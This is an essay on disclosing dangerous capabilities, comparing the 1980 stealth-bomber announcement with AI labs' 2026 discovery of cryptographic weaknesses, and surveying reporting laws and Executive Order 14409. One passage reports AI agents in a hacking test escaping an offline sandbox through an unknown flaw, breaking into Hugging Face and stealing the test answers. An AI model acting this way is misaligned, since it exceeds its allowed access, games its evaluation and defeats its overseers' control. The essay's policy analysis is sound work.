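Brown said that leaks had forced him to speak. There were rumors in 2026 too. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that people on social media were claiming an AI had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. A timeline in the security blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) includes a November 30 report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on mathematics that might break encryption. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". But the NSA had a reason to speak that Brown lacked, because thousands of organizations had to replace vulnerable systems. Nothing public shows whether the rumors affected when the NSA spoke.

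The companies' statement of December 5 looks more like Brown's press conference. It followed what Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls a messy and confusing disclosure. Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards that same Monday, and many people couldn't tell whether the NSA meant that attack. The companies' statement cleared this up by saying the two were unrelated. The companies also used it to argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, much as Brown had used his press conference to defend the administration's bomber policy.

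Brown advertised how powerful stealth was, whereas the companies played down the danger, because different people needed to act in each case. A countermeasure to stealth would have hurt the United States, so the Pentagon withheld the details that would help anyone build one. With a cryptographic weakness, the countermeasure is to replace the algorithm, and the NSA wanted as many people as possible to do that. Withholding details in 2026 hindered attackers but also left defenders unsure what to replace first.

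The NSA's repair advice may have revealed which algorithms were vulnerable. Its technical advisory told operators to look for certain algorithms, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026) pointed out the same day, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that this covered P-256, one of the most widely used curves, while the NSA still accepted RSA and P-384 as stopgaps. He concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, since the NSA had mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

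Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, and the same list might have appeared without any new attack. Hurst's argument is stronger on the wording alone, but Valsorda's guess soon got other support. On December 3 the security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. The Financial Times, as summarized in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), cited two people who said that RSA-2048 had not been broken. Google's Chrome team announced that from March 15, 2027, its browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that vouch for websites.

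Schneier warned that "broken" has a special meaning in cryptography. The best known attack on P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 270 million times faster but still impractical. Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the weaknesses merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or defeat the algorithms completely.

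Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gave a much broader hint. He confirmed on December 2 that "we were briefed on something". In posts collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. This is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report, unless Prince was being cautious or deliberately vague.

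If the reports about P-256 are right, the target stayed secret for about a day. The method has stayed secret so far, which matters much more. Still, it isn't obvious what the companies gained by refusing to name the algorithms after December 3, since attackers already had a likely target and ordinary users had only several rumors to go on.

Some of those users held Bitcoin, whose wallets rely on elliptic-curve signatures to prove ownership. On December 3, the price fell as low as $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed that day's selling "in significant part" to the NSA's call. bloomingbit noted that there was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to recover a wallet's private key. The companies' reassurance two days later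 did not stop the decline, and Tangermann reports that Bitcoin was at around $46,500 by December 7. It had been falling since early September, so the cryptography scare explains only part of the loss. Still, the vague official news about cryptography may have led people to sell assets that were not in danger, a kind of harm Brown never had to consider when vague official news about stealth produced some bad newspaper stories.

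### What a rival learns from bare existence

Brown could reasonably disclose that stealth existed because a rival who knew about it was still a long way from having it. The Soviets would have needed radar test ranges, new factories and years of flight testing. By contrast, a mathematical attack may fit in a short paper once someone has found it, so most of the work lies in the search. The main risk for a searcher is that no attack exists, and an official announcement that one does removes that risk.

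The companies also disclosed that researchers testing AI models had found the weaknesses, that the weaknesses lay in the mathematics rather than in faulty software, and that the new standards did not share them. Defenders needed to know these things, but a rival laboratory could also use each fact to decide where to look. Two companies made the discovery independently, which is a reason to think a third could too. The companies may have withheld the exact discovery dates because these could help an outsider work out which generation of model was good enough to find the weaknesses.

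By December, however, rivals already knew that AI could find new cryptographic attacks. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked against a cut-down version of the common cipher AES. Anthropic could publish both because neither affected systems in use. The Information's report had also listed the kinds of problem that worried OpenAI, including factoring and discrete logarithms, the type of problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on. The December announcements mainly added that AI had found an attack on something people were using.

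The NSA could have tried to hide even the discovery's existence by giving the same advice and citing only quantum computers. But officials had used that argument for years, and Whitehouse complained that some organizations treated the deadlines as optional because a powerful enough quantum computer "may never turn up". A confirmed discovery is harder to dismiss, which is a better reason for acknowledgement than Brown had in 1980 because it doesn't depend on the secret having leaked. It is unclear how much acknowledgement will speed up organizations' response. Britain did not change its own timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

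Replacing the algorithms will not protect messages that adversaries have already recorded, either. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt once they have the means. A recorded message protected by one of the weak algorithms stays private only until the adversary holding it finds a practical attack, which is a strong reason to keep the method secret for as long as possible.

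## The case for saying nothing until the capability is in use

General Richard Ellis wanted to keep the stealth bomber's existence secret, not just how it worked. On August 14, 1980, the day The Washington Post reported on the bomber on its front page, he cabled General Lew Allen, the Air Force chief of staff, that the story "brought the hair up on the back of my neck". Ellis commanded the crews who would have had to fly the bomber into Soviet airspace. He wrote that giving the Soviets years of warning about a system they had to counter would "sound the death knell of that system". (The House Armed Services Committee printed his message in 1981 but deleted the number of years.) He asked Allen to act immediately to discredit the story.

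Ellis testified that Allen very much agreed with him. The investigations subcommittee thought most senior officers did too, though only Ellis had openly objected. Reagan's adviser William Van Cleave similarly told The Christian Science Monitor that the announcement "essentially compromises whatever prospects of success the program might have". Above all, these critics feared giving adversaries an early warning, and the subcommittee thought Brown's official confirmation had made that warning much more useful than the leaks had.

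### What a warning costs

The damage from a warning depends on how soon the capability will enter service and how long the rival needs to counter it. Mahnken quotes a 1984 CIA report that estimated that the Soviets needed about a decade to develop a new system. If Soviet engineers had started on a better radar the day after Brown's press conference, they would have fielded it around 1990, the earliest date the subcommittee expected for the bomber. The bomber would then have had no years in service before facing the new radar. It would have had ten if the engineers had started only when it entered service. The F-117 was about three years from service in August 1980, so the same warning would have left it about seven years before the new radar arrived.

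An early announcement therefore hurts most when the capability is far from ready. The subcommittee was right that the bomber was far from ready, since the B-2 first flew in 1989 and was still in operational testing in 1997.

The argument is weak where it assumes that an announcement is enough for a rival to start work on a useful radar. Mahnken thinks that even when a weapon's existence is public, a rival usually can't learn enough to build effective countermeasures until someone uses the weapon or its details get out. If so, Brown's press conference shortened the bomber's effective life by much less than ten years.

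The subcommittee also warned that the Soviets would copy stealth as they had copied the atom bomb. The bomb is an awkward example for the subcommittee's argument, because the United States kept quiet about it until using one, and Soviet spies had already been reporting on the project for years.

### The rules the subcommittee wanted

The subcommittee called the press conference "a serious mistake" and the Pentagon's system for protecting secrets "deplorable". It had good grounds for the second complaint. Admiral Murphy, who set security policy, testified that he had no list of what was secret. When secret information appeared in the press, the assistant secretary for public affairs was the first official to hear about it, and checked whether the Pentagon had already released it, not whether it was still classified.

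The members recommended that one official keep a complete record of the most secret programs, including who knew about them and who declassified any part of them, when and why. Such a record would be useful under any disclosure policy. In 1980 it would have settled whether stealth was still officially secret when Perry briefed Schemmer.

Their proposed review panel is harder to defend. Even the Secretary of Defense would have needed its review before declassifying a vital secret, which is a sensible check on a politician who may want to announce good news. But the panel would probably have favored secrecy, because the members they named were intelligence officials, the Pentagon's top security official and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All of them have reasons to keep military secrets, and none represents people who might need to know one.

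The subcommittee also wanted a law like Britain's Official Secrets Act, under which officials would designate the most important military secrets and anyone who published one would face penalties. Alternatively, the law would require publishers to name their source. Neither version deals well with the article Schemmer wrote in 1978 from unclassified sources. The subcommittee praised him for withholding it, but a ban on publishing designated secrets might have let prosecutors charge him if he had published it, even though he had worked the secret out without a leak.

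### Silence and denial

The subcommittee advised responding to a leak with "no comment". It quoted Sam Rayburn, a former Speaker of the House: "Nobody can ever blame you for something you didn't say." Ellis had asked for true stories to be discredited, which means trying to make people believe something false, whereas declining to comment only withholds information. The subcommittee praised Ellis's courage but did not recommend deception.

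Brown had objected that people take "no comment" as confirmation. They do if officials deny false stories and decline to comment only on true ones. Officials reveal much less if they refuse to discuss any story about secret weapons, including the absurd ones. That rule is hard to keep, and Perry broke it at the press conference by denying the report of three crashes. His denial made Brown's refusal to discuss the test program sound like an admission.

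Denial also puts officials' credibility at risk, and they may later need people to believe them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US government offices said the newly found cryptographic weaknesses posed no "immediate and widespread threat". People would have had little reason to believe that reassurance if reporters had just caught the NSA denying a true story.

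### The F-117's five silent years

Brown had announced stealth but not the F-117, so the Air Force could still keep that aircraft secret. It had ten ready for operations in October 1983 and did not acknowledge them until November 10, 1988. The case is an imperfect test of Ellis's policy because the Soviets had already heard from Brown that the technology worked, but it does show what keeping a weapon secret for five years of service involved.

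Hiding a whole unit took deception as well as silence, including deception of the Air Force's own people. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993), the Air Force told early recruits that they would be testing electronics on the A-7, an aging attack jet, and then told them the truth one at a time. F-117s flew only at night, from a remote base in Nevada. Passenger jets took most of the base's 2,500 workers there on Mondays and back on Fridays, and their families knew not to ask where they had been. Al Whitley, the first operational pilot, flew the aircraft in October 1982, and his wife heard about it on the television news six years later.

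The secrecy protected the F-117's shape and fleet size well. In 1986 the Testor company sold a model kit of an "F-19 Stealth Fighter" that, as Mahnken notes, looked little like the real aircraft. When an F-117 crashed near Bakersfield, California, that July, the Air Force refused to say what type of aircraft it was. The Washington Post's sources put the operational fleet at about fifty, roughly twice the true number.

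The F-117's shape became public soon after the Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft. Pilots began flying it by day, according to the Associated Press' *Wraps Off, Stealth Joins Day Shift*. The official photograph had shown it only from an oblique angle, but five months later a trade magazine published a telephoto picture that revealed its outline, wing sweep and W-shaped trailing edge, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*. The angles of an aircraft's edges help determine where it reflects radar energy. This episode supports Ellis better than anything that happened in August 1980, though the Pentagon could have acknowledged the F-117 and kept flying it only at night.

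It isn't clear that the exposure did any harm. In the 1991 Gulf War, F-117s flew 1,300 missions in 43 days without loss or damage. Iraq was a weaker opponent than the Soviet Union, but stealth still worked in combat more than ten years after Brown's press conference.

The Pentagon revealed the F-117 because it could no longer justify the expense of keeping it secret. A second F-117 had crashed in October 1987, followed by an A-7 from the same unit, and outside experts were working out what the A-7s were for. The timing was partly political. Mahnken says the Reagan administration, which had accused the Carter administration of exploiting stealth before the 1980 election, waited until just after the 1988 election.

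Secrecy also kept information from Americans who could have used it. Richelson (2013), who compiled declassified documents on the program, found that a Top Secret 1985 intelligence estimate on Soviet reactions to stealth had copied a diagram of stealth design from *Aviation Week*. The diagram was based on guesses about the stealth fighter that were badly wrong. Richelson suggests that the Air Force may have limited what the analysts could learn or use. Yet in the mid-1980s the Reagan administration secretly invited Britain to join the F-117 program, according to TWZ's *Reagan Invited Thatcher To Join The Top Secret F-117 Program*.

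Secrecy may have done its most serious harm in 1986, when the United States bombed Libya in response to an attack on a Berlin nightclub. Mahnken reports that the Air Force nearly used the F-117, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal it. Richelson tells the story in almost the same words, and Mahnken's source is the memoir of Ben Rich, whose division built the aircraft, so the story may rest on one witness with a stake in the aircraft. The raid went ahead without the F-117, and the United States lost an F-111 bomber and its two crew, though nobody can say whether stealth would have saved them.

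If the story is true, it shows a problem with staying silent until first use. Using the weapon ends the secret, so there is always a reason to save it for a more important war. Once the F-117 was public, the Pentagon was much more willing to use it. The Los Angeles Times' *1st Combat for Stealth Fighter* reported that about six of them flew over Panama in December 1989 and dropped 2,000-pound bombs near a barracks to stun the troops inside. This did not test stealth, because Panama had no radar defenses, according to an Air Force unit history on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon website.

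A hidden weapon can't deter anyone, either. Mahnken quotes George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, as saying "There's no deterrence in a black program," and adds that a rival who underestimates a country's forces may be more willing to attack. On the other hand, a country known for hiding weapons and revealing them later may make rivals cautious about what else it has. The F-117 probably lost less deterrent value than most secret weapons would, because the Soviets knew from Brown's announcement, which Ellis had opposed, that the United States was developing stealth aircraft.

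### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) states the argument for silence more generally. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. So can a general idea, since a capable developer who learns that fission can power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Even drawing attention to public information can be hazardous, because an adversary has many ways to do harm and doesn't know which are worth pursuing.

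Brown's policy protected the data but revealed the idea and drew attention to it. That attention is the best answer to the objection that stealth had been in print since 1976, because a Soviet planner could ignore a trade newsletter more easily than a statement by the US Secretary of Defense.

The argument is stronger for AI. Announcing that an unreleased model can find a certain kind of attack may prompt rivals to look for it too, as with the cryptographic weaknesses, and it also shows attackers what to try with the models they already have. If a developer says which test result would make a model too dangerous to release, attackers learn which skills to look for, and a competitor can train a model to score just below that threshold. The US government treats the threshold of cyber capability that makes a system a "covered frontier model" as classified.

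Disclosure is also irreversible, whereas a developer that stays silent can still publish later. If it doesn't know whether publishing would help attackers more than defenders, waiting gives it time to find out. But waiting has drawbacks, and the developer loses the choice if someone else discovers the same thing first.

The December 2026 statement by Anthropic and OpenAI is a recent defense of withholding, though not of complete silence. The companies kept their methods and discovery dates secret. They also said they had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The Pentagon didn't need similar safeguards for the F-117, because the aircraft couldn't help anyone build another. But if an AI developer sells a model with a dangerous capability, keeping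 quiet about that capability hides very little.

Bostrom catalogues the harms of information without weighing them against its benefits, and he does not argue that secrecy is generally best. He warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. Partial secrecy caused trouble in December 2026. Caputo and colleagues describe cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how serious the threat was, amid rumors that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. By December 5 a US official was telling people that they did not need to hoard food. The rumors had started before the NSA spoke, which counts against the conclusion Ellis might have drawn, that the agency should have kept quiet.

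### The people who need the warning

The main reply to Ellis is that silence also stops people at risk from preparing. That wasn't a problem with stealth, because the people most at risk were the Soviets, and Ellis wanted them unprepared. But a weakness in widely used software or cryptography also threatens the banks and hospitals of the country that discovers it, and they can't prepare if nobody tells them.

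Mahnken cites the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, who call a capability "clandestine" when countermeasures can sharply reduce its value, usually because it exploits a weakness the enemy could repair. Stealth fits this description poorly, because replacing a national radar network takes many years. The term better suits an attack on a cryptographic algorithm, which is useless against new messages once the target has switched to another algorithm. A government that wants to use such an attack therefore has a stronger reason for silence than Ellis had, but one that wants to protect its own people has a stronger reason to speak, because switching algorithms would protect their new messages.

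The case for silence also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adversary has a 10 percent chance each year of finding a weakness independently, that an announcement raises this to 25 percent, and that defenders then need three years to finish repairs. Over those three years, the adversary has a 27 percent chance of finding the weakness under silence and a 58 percent chance after an announcement, so silence looks better. But if the silence continues and nobody makes repairs, the chance reaches 65 percent after ten years. Faster repairs would strengthen the case for an announcement. If the announcement gives attackers a much bigger clue, silence may be better for longer.

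If others can discover a capability, a developer who says nothing until it is in use also may not control when that happens. The United States decided when the F-117 first went into combat, so it could choose when to give up the secret. But a criminal or a foreign intelligence service may be the first to use a cryptographic weakness. A bank that hasn't been warned by then will learn about the weakness from the attack, and it may not notice the attack.

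## The case for early confidential reporting to overseers and defenders

Brown and Ellis argued over what the public, and therefore the Soviets, should hear about stealth. Supporters of early confidential reporting think that whoever develops a dangerous capability should first tell a small group of overseers and defenders in private, and that what to tell the public can be decided later. Overseers, such as legislators, can question the work or refuse to fund it. Defenders, such as software companies and security agencies, can protect people from the capability.

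The Pentagon did almost the reverse in August 1980. Perry briefed Benjamin Schemmer for publication, and two days later told the full House Armed Services Committee to keep the program absolutely secret. Almost no members of Congress had known about stealth before that spring.

Earlier briefings would have helped members of Congress judge what they heard in 1980. By the time Perry briefed more of them, Congress was already fighting about bombers, and many members distrusted his claims. A senator who had followed the program since 1977 could have compared those claims with three years of costs and test results, and judged whether anything had changed by August to justify an announcement.

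Briefing legislators carries a risk of leaks. Air & Space Forces Magazine argued in October 1980 that the best way to protect stealth would have been to stop passing information to a widening circle in Congress and the press. The timing is consistent with a leak from Congress, since the first leak came in June, soon after Perry had briefed more than a hundred people on Capitol Hill. But nobody identified the source, and thousands of workers also knew something of the program. Even if a legislator was to blame, that is mainly an argument against briefing a hundred people in the middle of a political fight, and a much weaker one against briefing ten of them three years earlier.

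### The rules for secret military programs

In December 1987 Congress ordered the Pentagon to report on its secret programs every year, in section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The law initially let the Pentagon report a change in a program's status up to 30 days after making it. In 1990 Congress added a right to be notified in advance. The Pentagon may not start a special access program until it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses and waited 30 days. At least 14 days before declassifying information about such a program, it must send the committees its reasons and details of any planned announcement. In exceptional circumstances it can give less notice, but it must still report before the announcement and explain the delay.

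Brown could not have met the 14-day deadline, because he would have had to notify the committees by August 8, three days before the *Aviation Week* item appeared. He could have used the exception, and the leaks were a fair reason to do so. Even then, Perry would have had to notify the committees before he gave Schemmer anything newly declassified, and the notice would have had to mention any press conference then planned. The committees would have had no veto, but they could have objected in private. They would also have had a written record of why Brown declassified the program, which Stratton's subcommittee never managed to get.

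To limit leaks, the law lets the Secretary of Defense waive full reporting. If the Secretary decides that including some information in a report would harm national security, that information goes only to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee, eight people in all. An Air Force instruction described by the Federation of American Scientists gives the committees' other members access to all programs that aren't "waived" in this way. Eight people can keep a secret better than a hundred, but they are less likely to notice a flawed radar test or a misleading benchmark score, especially if they can't ask an expert.

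Some of these protections are weaker than they look. Section 119 still describes annual reports on each program's cost and milestones, but according to a note elsewhere in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon has not had to send them since the end of 2021, when the requirement ended as part of a broad reduction in reports to Congress. The Pentagon may still send them, and according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal law, officials may not deny the defense committees access to classified programs under their jurisdiction.

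Presidents also dispute how far Congress can bind them here. In May 2017 President Trump signed a spending act with a similar 30-day rule, but said he might not follow it when he had to act promptly to protect extraordinarily sensitive information. The Federation of American Scientists thought the rule was well within Congress's powers, citing a 1973 Supreme Court opinion that Congress could set its own procedures for classifying information, but a committee can't easily object if it doesn't know a program exists.

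Section 119 covers only reporting to overseers. It doesn't require the Pentagon to warn anyone who may have to defend against the capability, an omission that was natural for weapons meant for use against other countries.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The most complete early plan for warning defenders about AI came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. For *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and revised the plan as the experts criticized it. They took its outline from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw often tell those who can fix it before telling the public.

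The process starts with a "finder", who discovers that a model can do something dangerous. The finder may be the developer, a testing firm it has hired, an independent researcher or a government laboratory. The finder reports to a coordinator, preferably a federal office that can protect the finder legally. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the defenders who can act on it. For a hacking capability, those might be the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the companies that run power grids. For a biological capability, they might be the health department and the firms that make DNA to order.

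The reports have to stay confidential because a warning is only useful while defenders have a head start. O'Brien and colleagues think defenders have one as long as attackers either don't know the capability is available or can't get a model that has it. Attackers can learn about the capability from a leak or a boastful post, and they can get a model by stealing one or by waiting until another developer trains one that is equally capable.

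In one of the proposal's worked examples, a company finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA checks the tests, finds the results alarming, and informs the National Security Council. The company tightens security around the model, and agencies then use the model to find and patch weaknesses across several industries. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

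That ending depends heavily on the rival being a year behind. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the cryptographic weaknesses they revealed in December 2026, and the public doesn't know how far apart the discoveries were. If a rival is two months behind, agencies will have patched only some of the weaknesses when the attack comes. Early reporting is then more valuable, because agencies need every week they can get for patching, but it may not be enough.

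Many of the experts complained that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague, which is a serious problem for any duty to report one. Companies may overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports if they fear a penalty for silence, or send nothing if they are unsure whether the law protects their reports. Companies also worried that officials would leak their trade secrets. Some reports could also be legally risky. For instance, someone who shows that a model can work out nuclear secrets might be breaking the laws that protect those secrets.

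The United States already had a reporting rule at the time. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of the largest models to send the government some of their test results. The order relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that earlier administrations had used only for limited surveys of the defense industry, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that relying on this section could cause legal trouble. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

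Companies can also warn defenders without a coordinator. Anthropic delayed the general release of its model Claude Mythos in 2026 and gave a preview to 150 key players in cyber defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. These defenders could then patch flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic also announced the model publicly, so the capability's existence was not secret. But a small hospital or a foreign bank could not demand to be included in the preview.

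### Executive Order 14409

The federal government set up its own version on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its tests cover only cyber capabilities. The order gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models qualify.

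A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The order sets no minimum period for this access. Separately, the Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure share the work of finding and confirming software flaws and distributing patches.

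The Treasury's clearinghouse has a narrower job than the coordinator in the 2024 proposal. It handles flaws in particular pieces of software, whereas the coordinator would have received reports about what a model can do. A weakness in the mathematics of cryptography doesn't fit neatly into the clearinghouse's job, because the remedy is to replace an algorithm everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI reported such weaknesses to the government anyway. The order also doesn't mention Congress, so an agency that learned a model could disable a power grid would have no duty under the order to tell legislators.

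The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises practical doubts about the voluntary process. It may miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. If the scheme works, federal computers may hold sensitive details of the most capable models along with data on cyber threats, which would make them a target. This leak problem is worse than the one in 1980, when a senator who talked about stealth gave the Soviets a hint, because a thief who copies a list of unpatched flaws can start using it the same day.

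The NSA is also an awkward choice of recipient, because it spies on foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. If a developer reports that its model can break into a common operating system, the agency has reason both to get the flaw it exploits fixed and to keep it open. The order provides for restrictions on "use" when developers grant access, but doesn't say which uses developers can rule out. Three days after the order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". So the government has a reason besides defense to want early access to a dangerous model.

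The NSA's conduct in December 2026 was fairly reassuring on this point. After the companies reported the cryptographic weaknesses, it urged operators to replace vulnerable systems and informed Britain, instead of keeping quiet and reading other people's messages. It may also have done some of that without outsiders knowing. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a coordinator that no single party could unduly influence. The Treasury comes closer to that than the NSA, but under the order the NSA decides which models matter.

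Some critics say the order isn't really voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute. Breaking Defense explains that the NSA assesses models with a classified test and may or may not tell developers the results. Koopman's point is a good one for a model on public sale, which the NSA can test at any time. It is weaker for an unreleased model, which the NSA can't test without access.

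The order's defenders have a harder time explaining what happened ten days after Trump signed it. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing of AI models, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly after learning that users could get around their safeguards. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone, and the department let selected partners back in on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after Anthropic had made progress on its safeguards. For eighteen days, officials acted as a licensing authority would, deciding whether the public could use an American company's product.

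The trouble began with models that Anthropic had already released, so it isn't a good reason for developers to avoid showing the government a dangerous model. An early private test might have exposed the weak safeguards before customers depended on them. The administration had also tried to make joining easy. Trump rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day period, and White House adviser David Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily check how it is working.

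### Reporting duties in California, New York and Europe

Most of the duties that state laws impose on AI developers apply before anything has gone wrong, such as publishing a transparency report before releasing a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, also requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, but according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that takes two weeks to make that determination may therefore report no sooner in New York than in California.

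New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Incident reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They need to include only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

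An incident in July 2026 showed how much these laws leave out. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model could hack, in an environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

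In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report any of this. California, New York and Illinois use the same four-category definition of a critical safety incident. Three categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and only if the incident shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may have met some of these conditions, but it is far from clear that they met all of them.

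The underlying problem is that a developer has to know how serious an incident was before it knows whether to report it. Arnold and Llerena would extend the duty to unexpected events and signs of advanced capabilities, even when nobody is hurt. To limit the work involved, a company could send a brief notice at first and a full account once it had dealt with the problem. This broader test would probably cover the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, which the present definition probably doesn't cover because finding a weakness doesn't injure anyone.

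California and New York also require regular reports to officials before any harm occurs. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. In California, summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also gives a three-month interval. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A "large" developer in California has annual revenue above $500 million, so the new maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

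It isn't clear what the states would do with an alarming summary. Neither office specializes in defending computer networks, so a warning about a hacking capability is useful mainly if the office passes it on. New York's office may send reports to other government bodies at its discretion, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, although these are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters to national security.

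The European Union's AI Act requires notice earlier: a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer learns that it will. Developers can count operations, so there is little room for dispute about when the rule applies, but the count doesn't measure any specific capability. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

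The AI Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, so OpenAI could argue that the unreleased model's part in the July break-in fell outside it. Where the Act does apply, the Commission may share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena point out that the US government could learn about American models this way, though a warning from a California company would have to go through the EU first.

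### Models that outsiders have never heard of

A leading developer's best model is usually one that it hasn't announced. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Staff need weeks to make a newly trained model refuse harmful requests and run cheaply, and meanwhile they use it themselves, partly for research on its successors. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

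Executive Order 14409 barely covers such models. Its 30-day window runs up to a planned release to trusted partners, so it doesn't apply to a model that the developer keeps for itself. The order lets developers ask about models under development, but it is unclear whether the government would then test them. The institute says that the government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model. The June export controls had a similar gap. They named two models and did not apply to a successor that, some reports suggest, Anthropic finished training later that month.

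Theft is the best reason to care about this. A foreign spy who stole an undisclosed model could have better hacking tools than the American agencies and companies trying to keep the spy out. The institute offers three remedies:

- Agencies could read the order's voluntary framework as covering undisclosed models, and ask for access as soon as a model matches or beats the company's best.
- The president could require top companies to submit covered models at that same moment.
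- The president could require or invite regular reports, perhaps monthly, on what undisclosed models can do, how much computing power they use and how secure they are.

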